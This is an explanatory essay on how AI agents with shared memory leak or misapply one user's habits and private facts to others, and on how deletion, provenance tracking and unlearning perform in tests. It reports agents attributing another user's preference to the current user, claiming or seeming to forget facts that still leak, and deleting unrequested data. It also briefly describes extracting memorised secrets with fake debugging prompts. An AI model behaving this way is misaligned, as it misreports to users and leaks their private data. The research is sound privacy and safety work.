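These rates measure how often an agent goes wrong once a misleading habit is in its prompt, not how often a real team would run into the problem. The researchers wrote each habit so that reusing it would cause an error, and chose later tasks that closely resembled the original ones. The hospital agent's memory held only five entries, and the software loaded four of them for each question, so the habit nearly always reached the prompt. In a store with thousands of entries, it often would not be loaded.

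The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. The percentages are consistent with 59 of 99 runs on MIMIC-III, 87 of 123 on eICU and 31 of 54 on Slack, but all these runs come from 34 habits, and the three repeats of each pair used a setting that makes a model's output as consistent as possible.

Some of the Slack cases are debatable. In one, the agent had stored a rule that the #general channel in "our workspace" was reserved for official announcements. A later user asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, but the agent posted it in #random. Yang and colleagues count this as contamination. But if the workspace really had that rule, a careful human colleague might have done the same, or at least mentioned the rule. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether the rule belonged to one user or to everyone, and its memory did not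 record that.

All the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a newer one. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested four later models, including DeepSeek v4-flash and Gemini 3 Flash. In one condition, the agents could see other users' preferences, each labelled with its owner, and were told not to apply them to the current user. The team checked the tasks that the agents failed for misuse of these preferences. They confirmed it in 235 of 6,809 failures (3.5%) in a test of everyday services such as food delivery, and in 166 of 4,904 (3.4%) in a coding test.

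In one of these cases, a user asked for a milk tea. The agent remembered that this user wanted extra ice, but it ordered the drink hot, as another user had once done, and attributed the choice to the current user's earlier preference. In another case, an agent bought a business-class ticket because a different user liked to fly that way.

The 3.4% and 3.5% rates are not comparable with the 57–71% in *No Attacker Needed*. Hu and colleagues labelled the preferences, did not select them to cause errors, and counted misuse only among failed tasks, many of which failed for other reasons. They also used a language model as the judge and did not measure how many cases it missed. On the coding test, the rate was 0.3% for DeepSeek but 10.7% for Gemma 4. Newer models can evidently still make this mistake, even when preferences are labelled, but it is unclear whether they make it less often than GPT-4o.

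### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model rewrites each exchange before it enters the shared store. The model keeps the basic question, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removes personal definitions, formatting requests and ways of working. If it cannot separate the two kinds of content, it stores nothing.

As the table shows, this nearly eliminated contamination on Slack but was less effective on eICU and MIMIC-III. Slack memory consists of conversation, so once the cleaner deleted the sentence that stated a habit, little of the habit remained. The hospital agent also stored code, which the cleaner mostly left unchanged.

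In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaner removed the user's special request from the stored question but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked for the ordinary change from the first reading to the last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. The code looks like a poor answer to the original request too, because the gap between the highest and lowest readings is not the size of the change from first to last, so the later user seems to have inherited a coding error as well as the first user's habit.

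A better cleaner could find and delete a rounding step, which is usually a single instruction, but a habit of procedure can shape the whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order, so there is no one line to remove. To avoid this, the paper suggests storing a cleaned description of the task and writing new code each time. This would take more computing time and lose some of the benefit of the earlier solution. The experiment could not show how much less useful cleaning makes a stored exchange, because the agent could already do every later task without one.

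Hu and colleagues built ShareMem, which keeps preferences out of shared lessons in a different way. Each shared lesson lists which preferences matter for a task but leaves their values blank. The lesson for a budget might be "look up how this user rounds" instead of "round to ten", and the agent would search only the current user's memory. In the tests of everyday services, all four models had a higher average success rate with ShareMem than when they could also see other users' labelled preferences. For someone like Bob, whose memory is still empty, the approach needs a sensible default, such as the exact amount for an expense claim.

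### When is a lesson general?

Suppose an assistant has learned two facts from a laboratory: "this API needs a date in ISO format" and "this team is testing protein X". An API is an interface through which programs exchange data, and the ISO format writes 5 December 2026 as 2026-12-05. Both facts will still be true when Bob uses the assistant. But the company that runs the API sets the date format, and anyone can discover it by sending a request. The team itself chose the protein, and outsiders may have no way to learn about that choice except through the assistant.

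Alice's rounding habit has the opposite problem. It reveals almost nothing about her, but it is wrong for Bob. A lesson therefore has to pass two separate tests, one for whether it holds for the next user and one for whether it gives away something about the last. *Who Remembers What?* states this as a rule:

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

Aud(e) is the set of users and agents that may read an entry e. G(e) contains those for whom the entry is valid, and D(e) contains those it can reach without exposing the person it came from. The entry may go only to those in both G(e) and D(e).

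| Entry | Is it valid for Bob? | Does it expose a former user? |
|---|---|---|
| The API needs ISO dates | Yes, until the API changes | Rarely |
| Round costs to ten dollars | No | Hardly |
| "Last year" means the past 12 months | Only if he means that too | Hardly |
| The team is testing protein X | Yes | Yes |

The paper also has some evidence that lessons about how to do tasks, which can help any user, are separable from preferences, which are useful only to their owner. The researchers let agents build up memories, then gave some agents the wrong user's memories. These agents completed about as many tasks as before, but followed only 21–33% of their own user's document preferences, compared with 76–95% with the right memories.

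Software can make this separation fairly well. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that labels each new memory as either private or public, meaning open to all users. Measured against human-checked labels, five models labelled between 89.5% and 96.0% of memories correctly. The paper notes that many of the cases were ambiguous, but does not report how many errors exposed something private and how many only kept a useful fact from other users.

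The private label also covers only one of the two tests. A model could correctly judge a rounding rule harmless to share and so pass it on to people for whom it is wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) lists checking whom a memory applies to as a separate task from finding relevant memories.

A lesson is more likely to be valid if it comes from many users. If 50 people who have never met all had to change a date to ISO format, the API probably requires it. Agreement can mislead, though, because an entire department may round to ten dollars on its manager's instructions. Where possible, testing the lesson against something outside the users' records, such as the API itself, is more reliable.

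### What a shared playbook can reveal

Some agents keep their lessons in a playbook, a shared collection of methods that they update as they work. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of an agent that serves a research group. One member runs crystallography experiments, which show the structure of molecules, and the agent saves their preferred methods and settings. Another user later asks what the group has been doing. The agent summarises its playbook and reveals the first member's unpublished research.

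The following example is hypothetical, but its mechanism is plausible. Suppose Alice's playbook contains a temperature for growing crystals, a supplier of one unusual chemical, and a note to repeat a certain measurement. No entry names Alice or her protein, but a specialist who reads them all might work out what she is studying, because few proteins need that combination. The date of the latest entry would also show that the work is still going on.

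Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, measured how much of this kind of detail survives. Each agent in their system writes a lesson from its own work, with instructions to leave out names, values and anything else specific to the task. A central agent then merges the lessons from several users. Of the 1,123 sensitive details they looked for from the original work, a plain summary revealed 52%, an individual lesson 5.08%, and a merged update 0.09%, or one detail.

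The team also asked a language model to guess the original task from the lesson alone, then scored how similar the guess was to the real task description. The lesson scored 0.53, compared with 0.36 for a lesson from unrelated work and 0.80 for a plain summary. The paper treats 0.53 as close to the unrelated score, but it is about 40% of the way from that score to the summary's. So a lesson can hide nearly every detail and still give a fair idea of what somebody was working on, which may be what a scientist with unpublished research most wants to keep private.

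The benchmark used office and data tasks without real personal information, so rates for laboratory work could be higher or lower. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that cleaning was less successful with skills made from the conversations of 50 simulated people. Cleaning mostly removed superficial features of their writing and left much of their background and personality. But those skills were meant to imitate a person, so a playbook of methods should contain less personal information to begin with.

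Hiding the playbook from users would help only partly. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) shows that an outsider can infer the contents of a hidden skill by giving an agent ordinary tasks and comparing its behaviour with and without the skill.

### An exact test: differential privacy

Searching for known details can miss a combination of entries that nobody thought to look for. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by comparing the lessons the assistant would keep if Alice had used it with those it would keep if she never had. If the two sets would be almost the same, the lessons can reveal almost nothing about her.

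Let D be the histories of all users, and let D′ be the same collection without one user's whole history. M now stands for the process that turns histories into shared lessons, which includes some deliberate randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The process satisfies user-level differential privacy if, for every user and every S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's history can change the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

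Suppose δ is 0 and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice was among the users. Seeing the lessons can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% when ε = 0.1 and 95.3% when ε = 3. Because the limit depends so much on ε, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has promised very little.

A widely shared lesson can pass this test easily. In one hypothetical example, the API has rejected a date from 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users. The company counts these users, adds random noise that is typically about 10 in either direction, and keeps the lesson if the result is above 100. With noise of the right shape, this gives ε = 0.1. Without Alice, the count would be 299, and the company would almost certainly keep the lesson either way. If Alice were the only user affected, the count would be 1 with her and 0 without her, and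 the company would keep the lesson about once in 40,000 attempts in either case.

An assistant that has served only Alice has no crowd to hide her in. D is then her history and D′ is empty, so M(D′) is the memory of an assistant that has never served anyone. Let p be the chance that the assistant keeps a particular lesson after serving Alice, and q the chance that it would have the lesson anyway. The test requires:

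p ≤ e^ε × q + δ

If q is 1%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, p can be at most 1.1%. If a new assistant would never have the lesson, q is 0 and p must be 0 too. This applies to both the ISO date and protein X, because the test measures how much a lesson depends on Alice, not how sensitive it is. With q at 1%, raising ε to 3 would allow p to reach 20%, but it would also allow the 95.3% certainty above.

The assistant can still have the ISO lesson if it learns it from somewhere else. If the company gives every assistant the API's public manual, q is close to 1, and the lesson no longer depends on Alice. (The same comparison with a world in which she never used the assistant can also serve as a definition of deletion.)

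A lesson can pass the test and still contain a secret shared by several users. If ten of Alice's colleagues also use the assistant and all of them work on protein X, removing any one of them changes little. For a group of k people, the limit weakens from ε to kε. At ε = 0.1, the combined ε is 1 for ten people and 3 for 30. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the same weakening within one person's history. If a method protects single records and Alice mentioned her medication in 30 of them, the protection for that fact is 30 times weaker. The rule in *Who Remembers What?* also doesn't cover secrets that belong to a team, because it treats each private fact as belonging to one user.

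Differential privacy also does not test whether a lesson is correct for the next user. If 300 of 1,000 users round to ten dollars, the rounding rule can pass as easily as the ISO date, and it will still make Bob's claim wrong.

### Employees and lawyers

The law has long made a similar distinction for people who change jobs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law, says that a former employer cannot claim an employee's general skill, knowledge, training and experience as a trade secret, even if the employer paid for the training. But a departing employee may not use the employer's trade secrets. By this standard, a chemist who has learned to write dates for an API can do so in the next job, but cannot tell the new employer which protein the old employer is testing.

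Many cases are less clear. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a company that sold chickens from refrigerated vans sued its former sales manager, who had started a competing business. He and other former employees were using what they knew about the company's customers, routes and prices. The English Court of Appeal ruled for the former employees. One factor it considered was whether the disputed information could easily be separated from what an employee was free to use. The hospital agent's code raises the same difficulty, because the user's habit was part of an otherwise useful program.

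Lawyers have a stricter duty under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.9, which most US states have adopted in some form. A lawyer may not oppose a former client in the same or a substantially related matter unless that client agrees in writing. The lawyer also may not reveal what the client disclosed, or use it against the client unless it has become generally known. General knowledge of how a client's organisation works does not usually prevent the lawyer from taking a later case.

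The former client only has to show that the two matters overlap, because proving what the lawyer remembers would mean revealing the secret. A company could apply the same idea to an assistant by blocking all lessons from Alice's laboratory when Bob works for a direct competitor, however harmless each lesson looks. But the company would need to know that the two organizations compete, and finding out could require information that neither wants to share.

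Both comparisons concern secrets, so they hardly apply to Alice's rounding. They also rest on facts about people that do not hold for software. An employee cannot forget a skill on request, and a law requiring it would stop people from earning a living. An assistant has no career to protect, and its owner can reset it to the state it was in before it worked with Alice. It also does not have to turn Bob away, as a lawyer might, because it can serve him without loading anything it learned from Alice.

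A person also takes what they know to one new employer at a time, while a company can give what an assistant has learned to a million users overnight. English courts have tended to treat an employee who copies out a customer list more harshly than one who simply remembers some of the names. That distinction is hard to apply to an assistant, whose persistent memory is already a written record. The freedom employees have is therefore a weak argument for giving software the same freedom. Because software is easier to inspect and reset, it is reasonable to hold its makers to a higher standard.

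### Should an assistant keep general lessons?

The best reason to keep them is that they make agents more useful. *Who Remembers What?* tested seven agents running recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with five simulated users. A memory private to each pair of user and agent raised the success rate by 4.3 percentage points over no memory, while the best version that also shared lessons raised it by 16.3 points. In a second experiment, sharing raised the success rate by 10.1 points even on tasks that nobody had tried before. However, depending on the version, 0.9% to 4.8% of checks found that one user's preference had leaked into another user's memory.

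The benefit depends on how much experience the later user already has. Hu and colleagues divided the same web tasks among simulated users in three ways. When users had no experience of their own with a website, sharing raised success by 4.1 points. When users already knew the website in about half of the tasks, the gain was 1.3 points, and when they knew it in nearly all of them, the gain disappeared. This favours sharing with newcomers like Bob, though he would need other people's lessons less as he built up his own.

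Critics can reply that a company could get general lessons from manuals, its own tests or paid volunteers instead of customers' histories. Those sources would cover the ISO date but would miss some other lessons, because users bring problems that no tester thought of and manuals leave out faults that people discover only in use.

Sharing also spreads bad lessons. When Hu and colleagues replaced expert examples with the agents' own attempts, some of which had failed, success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. The groups had different kinds of examples, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits the case of the respiration code. A company can limit the damage by revising its lessons and removing poor ones. In one of the team's coding tests, this left a single shared lesson, and the agents scored higher than agents with 493 unrevised ones (71.7 against 68.6 out of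 100). Their score was not due to that lesson alone, because they also had lessons from their own users, but the result suggests that few lessons may be worth sharing.

A harder objection is that the lessons that save later users the most work are often those that former users have most reason to protect. Bob might learn from one error message that an API requires ISO dates, but he might need a year to find the conditions under which protein X forms crystals, and Alice's laboratory may already have spent that year. Supporters of sharing can point out that knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs, and that society benefits. But the laboratory can ask employees to keep its results confidential, and they can usually tell which results those are. An agent that writes its own playbook may share confidential results without anyone noticing.

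A team's agent can keep more than an assistant that is resold. It has many users with related work, so it can keep lessons that several people have confirmed independently or that it can check against an outside source. It should leave personal values blank and record where each lesson came from, so that someone can correct or remove it later. An assistant that has served only Alice cannot compare her with anyone else. Unless she chooses to pass something on, the company should clear what the assistant learned from her and give Bob the public manuals. His expense claim will then match his receipts, though he may have to work out a few things that she already knew.

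## What deletion can guarantee, and how agents do in tests

If an assistant has served only Alice, a company can erase its whole memory. Deletion is harder when Alice wants to remove one fact and keep the rest, or when a team's agent has to forget her but keep serving her colleagues. In those cases, a company that offers a delete button could be promising any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

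| Promise | What the company does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the user | Takes the fact off a list, or tells the model not to mention it | Everything |
| Original record removed | Deletes the message or saved memory | Summaries, profiles, index entries and routines made from it |
| Derived copies removed | Deletes or rewrites those as well | Gaps that show something is missing, and any effect on the model's weights |
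| As if she had never used it | Puts the system in the state it would have reached without her | Nothing, or only what came through other people, depending on the definition |

Alice cannot tell from outside which promise a company has kept. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out that a company generally cannot prove it has deleted something, because a dishonest one could keep a secret copy. They wrote for honest companies that want to check their own systems. Such a company first needs an exact definition of "as if she had never used it".

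### Two definitions of complete deletion

Garg and colleagues compare two worlds. In the real one, Alice gives a company some data and later asks the company to delete all of it. In the imaginary one, she never contacts the company. Other people use the company's service in both.

Let S be everything in the company's memory after the deletion, and let V be everything that other people have sent to the company or received from it. S₀ and V₀ are the same things in the world without Alice. The deletion is complete if, for every possible yes-or-no test:

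|Pr[test(S, V) = yes] − Pr[test(S₀, V₀) = yes]| ≤ ε

Here ε has to be so small that nobody could tell the two worlds apart in practice.

This definition covers faults that are easy to overlook. If a company stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can show its size and perhaps its owner. History-independent storage avoids this because its layout depends only on what it holds now. The company also has to track where it uses each person's data so that it can find and delete it.

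Because the test includes V, the company fails it by showing Alice's data to anyone else, even before she asks for deletion. If a shared agent tells Bob her door code, V contains the code and V₀ does not, whatever the company erases afterwards. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version of the test for companies that share data but make reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues object in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) that the strict version rules out any service where people learn about one another, such as a public bulletin board. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets the company use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, anything the company stores may depend on her only through her effect on other people.

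To check this, take the messages q that other people actually sent and replay them to a fresh copy of the software, without Alice. If the software makes no random choices, the result C(q) must match what the company really holds:

S = C(q)

If it does make random choices, as language models usually do, S must be about as likely to arise in the replay as in reality. The parameters ε and δ set how close the two probabilities must be, as they do in differential privacy.

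Suppose Bob asks a shared assistant which painkiller to buy. The assistant finds the record of Alice's blood thinner, tells him to avoid ibuprofen and saves its reply. Bob then asks it to put ibuprofen on his list of things to avoid. Later, Alice deletes her data.

Under deletion-as-control, Bob's request stays because it is one of the messages in q, even though he would never have sent it without Alice. The assistant's saved reply is not in q, and the assistant would probably have given different advice without Alice's record, so the company has to delete the reply or generate it again. Under the strict definition, the company had already failed when Bob read the reply.

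Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, propose a looser rule that separates deletion from privacy. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the company may keep any information about Alice that other people have already seen. A bulletin board that records who has read each post would never have to delete a post that somebody had read. This rule is too weak for a delete button, because an agent that logs its replies has a similar record and could keep Alice's door code forever after telling Bob once.

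The strict definition is the right target for an assistant that Alice sells, because nobody else should have seen her data. A team's agent cannot meet that definition while letting colleagues share anything, so deletion-as-control is a better target for it.

### Asking an assistant to forget

Many people would simply tell the assistant to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called BEMULA. They generated 50 conversations between invented users and an assistant, some as long as 3,500 turns, and inserted 135 requests to forget. Some requests covered one fact, a combination of facts, a whole category such as everything medical, or a period of time. Others asked the assistant to drop a conclusion it could draw from other facts, or to replace an old fact with a new one.

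Each conversation had a second version in which small talk replaced the requests. A system generally got credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the second version, so it could not score well by storing nothing.

The team tested six memory systems that developers can add to an agent, and also let two models reread the whole conversation instead of using a memory system. It asked the questions in a new session. To pass, a system had to report that the information was gone and withhold it under five kinds of trick question. It also had to learn a new fact of the same kind and still recall three unrelated facts. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests, or 1.5%, and most passed none.

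The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model and memory | Target facts stored | Target facts forgotten | Unrelated facts kept | Trick questions resisted | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole conversation | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whole conversation | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
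| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LightMem | 94.6 | 12.9 | 94.0 | 10.4 | 0 |

The pass rate is strict because one wrong answer out of many fails the whole request. But even when asked plain questions, no system forgot much more than half of the facts.

In most systems, the request never led to a deletion. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it saved the request as one more message. LightMem updates its memory only offline, after the conversation. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them.

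Other systems forgot too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted facts that nobody had mentioned in a request, including a user's street address. Its score of 20% for unrelated facts also reflects facts it never stored. DeepSeek, which had the whole conversation in its context, often said it did not have the information when asked about unrelated facts.

Replacing a fact worked best. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, but trick questions usually brought out the old one.

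Xie and colleagues used synthetic conversations and tested requests made in chat, not delete commands in a settings menu. Commercial assistants can have trouble with both kinds of request. In one example in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, the user deleted a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot brought the fact up again because it was still in the chat. In another, the user deleted the messages to Google's Gemini that mentioned Paris, but the remaining conversation still revealed the city.

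A deletion request can even make a fact easier to find. In one test in the same paper, a small model, GPT-5 nano, had access to its whole conversation. It correctly answered 89% of questions about certain facts before the user asked it to delete those facts, and 95% afterwards. The requests repeated the facts, which may have brought them closer to the questions in the model's prompt.

### Deleting the record but not its copies

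Even a working delete command can leave behind what the software has made from the deleted record. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured this by hiding three random codes in each of 500 chat histories, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, which the user called a private session token. There were more than five billion possible codes, so a model that produced the right one had almost certainly found it in memory.

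The agent stored each history either word for word, as key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. The researchers tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and fake debugging commands. On Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the extraction rate was 0.73 for word-for-word memory, 0.29 for key facts and 0.27 for one-sentence summaries. On GPT-4o mini, the rates were 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02.

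Key-fact summaries made Gemma only slightly less useful, lowering its score on questions that required knowing the user from 0.57 to 0.52. With word-for-word memory, looking up six pieces of history instead of one raised the extraction rate from 0.47 to 0.90, but with summaries, the number of pieces looked up made almost no difference in these histories.

For the deletion test, the researchers used 50 cases and compared five procedures:

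- Delete nothing.
- Remove the code from the original messages only.
- Remove it from the messages, then write new summaries from the cleaned text.
- Remove it from both messages and summaries, and drop any entries left empty.
- Replace it everywhere with a marker that shows a deletion.

With key-fact summaries on Gemma, the researchers could recover the code in 21% of cases, whether they deleted nothing or cleaned only the messages. The three procedures that also dealt with the summaries reduced the rate to zero. GPT-4o mini gave similar results.

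The 21% reflects how often summaries kept the code, not the chance that a deletion fails. Most summaries had already dropped the code, and cleaning the messages did nothing about those that had kept it. An ordinary fact would probably survive more often, because summaries are supposed to keep such facts. In the main experiment, Gemma's recall of facts that can be reworded hardly changed with key-fact summaries (0.44 to 0.43).

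The deletion test was small, and it used codes that software can find by exact match, which is easier than finding every mention of a medical condition. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether anything remained in caches or in the lists of numbers that memory software uses for searching.

### What stays in a running session

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did look at caches. It studied sessions that are still running when the user asks to delete a fact, which matters for agents that run for weeks. By then, the agent may have written summaries and plans that use that fact. The server also keeps a cache of the calculations the model made while reading the text so far.

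In each of 280 test sessions, the agent came across a fact in its memory or in a tool's output, used it, and then had to forget it. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges in the table cover three sets of tasks, and the last two columns come from smaller follow-up tests.

| What the researchers did | Fact leaked during a task | Fact leaked under any of six questions | Agent followed a withdrawn preference |
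|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed the source, kept summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Removed the source and everything derived from it | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Replayed the later steps without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Reran the whole session without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |

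Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the fact was still in the session. Telling the agent to forget the fact appeared to work perfectly in one set of tasks only because those tasks never called for it. When the researchers asked the agent what it was supposed to forget, it revealed the fact in at least 87% of sessions.

The last column measures influence that doesn't show in the wording of the agent's answers. In 30 scenarios, a user told the agent to avoid one of two similar companies and later withdrew the instruction. The baseline is 32%, which is how often an agent that had never seen the instruction avoided that company. After the researchers deleted the memory record, the agent avoided the company every time and never gave the reason, so searching its answers for the deleted words would not have revealed the influence. Alice's rounding habit could survive deletion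 in the same way.

The table also shows why removing every copy guarantees less than leaving the system as if Alice had never used it. Removing the fact and everything derived from it stopped the leaks, but also removed notes that the agent would have written anyway. The agent's later actions scored 0.22, compared with 0.37 when nothing was removed, on a scale where zero means the same actions as in a full rerun.

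Cutting only the fact out of the cache was worse. The agent still leaked it in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had used the fact to calculate the surrounding entries. The gap also disrupted the model's actions, which ended up further from those in the full rerun (0.47) than if nothing had been deleted.

### Using provenance to find the copies

Software can delete every copy of an item only if it can identify them all. A provenance record makes this possible by listing the earlier items that went into each item. Ding and colleagues name five properties that a long-running agent should maintain, including the preservation of provenance and the deletion of derived copies along with the original.

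*Eternal Sunshine* introduces a system called DeLLM, which notes which earlier messages were in the prompt when the model wrote each reply. Suppose a conversation has eight messages. In message 1 the user says that they live in Paris, and message 2 is the assistant's reply. Message 1 was also in the prompt for replies 4 and 8, but not for reply 6. If the user deletes message 1, DeLLM also deletes 2, 4 and 8, whether or not they mention Paris. In general, the set to delete is:

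Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m₁) ∪ Dep(m₂) ∪ …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the replies whose prompts contained m. The same rule then applies to each of those replies, so it also catches a reply that used another reply.

*Eternal Sunshine* reports a test of DeLLM with 100 invented people, each of whom told an assistant ten facts and then asked it to delete one. Two models that could read the whole conversation still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% that the models got by guessing. Answers about the facts the users wanted to keep remained correct.

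A simpler approach is to delete every message that resembles the request. In a test on 20 of the 100 people, this matched DeLLM's deletion rate only when "resembles" was defined very loosely. Correct answers about the other facts then fell from 100% to about 26%.

DeLLM depends on short prompts. Chat software normally includes the latest messages in every prompt, which makes each reply depend on everything before it. Deleting an early message would then mean deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most five relevant messages. With one small model, this lowered accuracy from 84% to 79% on a test of remembering conversations, but raised it from 68% to 89% on a test with longer messages.

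A provenance record also misses links that only a person would make. A user may say they live in Paris and later mention running beside the Seine. No reply connects the two messages, so deleting one leaves the other. DeLLM could also search for related messages, but would again risk deleting too much. The paper suggests showing users all proposed deletions and letting them confirm.

Summaries made from several people's messages need particular care. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the sources of each derived item. When a source disappears, the system deletes items that depended on it alone and keeps those with other sources, marking some as out of date. This protects other people's data, but if Alice's messages are deleted, a summary based on hers and Bob's could still contain information from hers. Rewriting the summary from the remaining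 messages, as in *Eternal Sunshine*, is safer.

DeLLM can count a message as deleted even if the software only marks it as unavailable to the model. That stops the message from affecting new answers, but it leaves data that someone with access to the storage could read. For Alice, the company should also erase the message itself.

Yao and colleagues use provenance to rebuild a session instead of cutting pieces out of it. The record shows the step τ at which the fact first appeared. Everything before τ is the same as it would have been without the fact, so the software can keep it. It then replays steps τ to T, the end of the session, with the same inputs minus the fact. The number of steps to repeat is:

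T − τ + 1

If the fact appeared at step 90 of 100, the software repeats 11 steps instead of all 100. In the tests, replay processed an average of 133 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 1,235 for a full rerun. The difference was larger because half of the later steps in those sessions had nothing to do with the fact.

Like deletion-as-control, replay leaves later inputs unchanged, so it can't account for a person who would have written something different. It also can't undo anything the agent has already done in the outside world, such as sending an e-mail.

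### Forgetting in the model's weights

If a provider has trained a model on Alice's conversations, checking that their influence is gone from the weights is much harder than checking that a record is gone from a memory store. The provider can look up a deleted record by its number, but it has no similar way to look up a conversation in the weights, because each conversation slightly changes a huge number of them and no weight belongs to one conversation alone.

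The most direct check would be to compare the model with one trained without Alice's data, but unlearning exists to avoid training a new model from scratch. Some methods divide the training data into parts and retrain only on the part that contained the deleted data. Most methods for language models instead adjust the existing weights and then test the model with questions. If the model fails to answer, the fact may be gone, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. *Eternal Sunshine* notes that other researchers have sometimes been able to extract supposedly forgotten data from a model after such an adjustment.

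Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* how hard the results are to interpret. They took two small models that had learned 4,000 facts about 200 invented authors and tried three unlearning methods to make them forget ten of the authors. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one.

The strongest forgetting also did the most damage to what the model should have kept. On Qwen3 8B, one method cut the score for the forgotten authors from 43.6 to 16.8, but the score for all the others fell from 43.4 to 19.1. The paper also gives an example in which the model made up an answer instead of saying it didn't know. An assistant that made up a medication for Alice would be more dangerous than one that remembered her real medication.

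The researchers then gave the models a memory store, and the scores for the forgotten authors rose in five of six cases. They conclude that memory can bring back answers that unlearning had removed. This is doubtful because, by their own description, the store contained no record of the forgotten authors. The retrieved notes may instead have led the models to write answers that shared more words with the correct ones. Giving the models a search tool lowered the scores for both forgotten and remembered authors, and Qwen3 8B often returned nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their scores do not show whether information is gone from the weights or the store.

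Wang and colleagues treat the model's weights and its saved memory together because a fact deleted from one can return from the other. If a fact remains in the weights, the model can repeat it in a conversation, and the software may then save it as a new memory. A fact left in memory can return to the weights if the provider trains on later conversations.

Their method clears the memory first. The software puts the deleted records on a blocklist so that no search can return them, follows the provenance record to the derived items, and erases the records. It then retrains the model to reduce two quantities at once, shown here in simplified form:

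loss = error on data to keep + λ × distance from a random model on data to forget

The random model is untrained, so its answers are close to noise. Moving the trained model towards it makes the trained model uncertain about the deleted data, while training only for wrong answers could make it confidently wrong. The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to forgetting. Clearing memory first keeps the deleted records from reappearing during retraining.

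The team tested the method on exam questions for doctors, with 100 questions to forget. Accuracy on those questions fell from 89% to 73%, while accuracy on new questions stayed above 90%. Changing the weights caused most of this drop. When the researchers tested the memory store separately, its accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%.

These numbers are weak evidence about private facts. The same model scored 78% on the exam without any memory store, so it could probably answer many of the "forgotten" questions from general medical knowledge, which would not include a private fact such as what Alice takes. The team also tested whether an outsider could tell which questions had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the outsider's score fell from 0.64 to 0.55, so some trace may have remained.

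A provider can avoid unlearning by using differential privacy, which means training the model so that no single person's data can affect it much. The model then retains little about Alice to remove, and Cohen and colleagues show that the provider can ignore deletion requests and still satisfy their definition. This holds even if every user asks for deletion, whereas the usual definitions of unlearning would then require a model about as useless as one trained on no data. But the provider has to plan for this before training.

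### Deleting Alice's blood thinner, layer by layer

Suppose Alice asks a team's assistant to forget which blood thinner she takes. She first mentioned the drug in a question about side effects. The software has to recognise her request as a command to delete, find her earlier question and erase it. It should not save the request, because the request names the drug again.

The assistant also saved a note about the drug and an index entry for finding it. Erasing the note is simple if the software recorded which message it came from. The index entry must also be erased because it is a numerical copy of the note.

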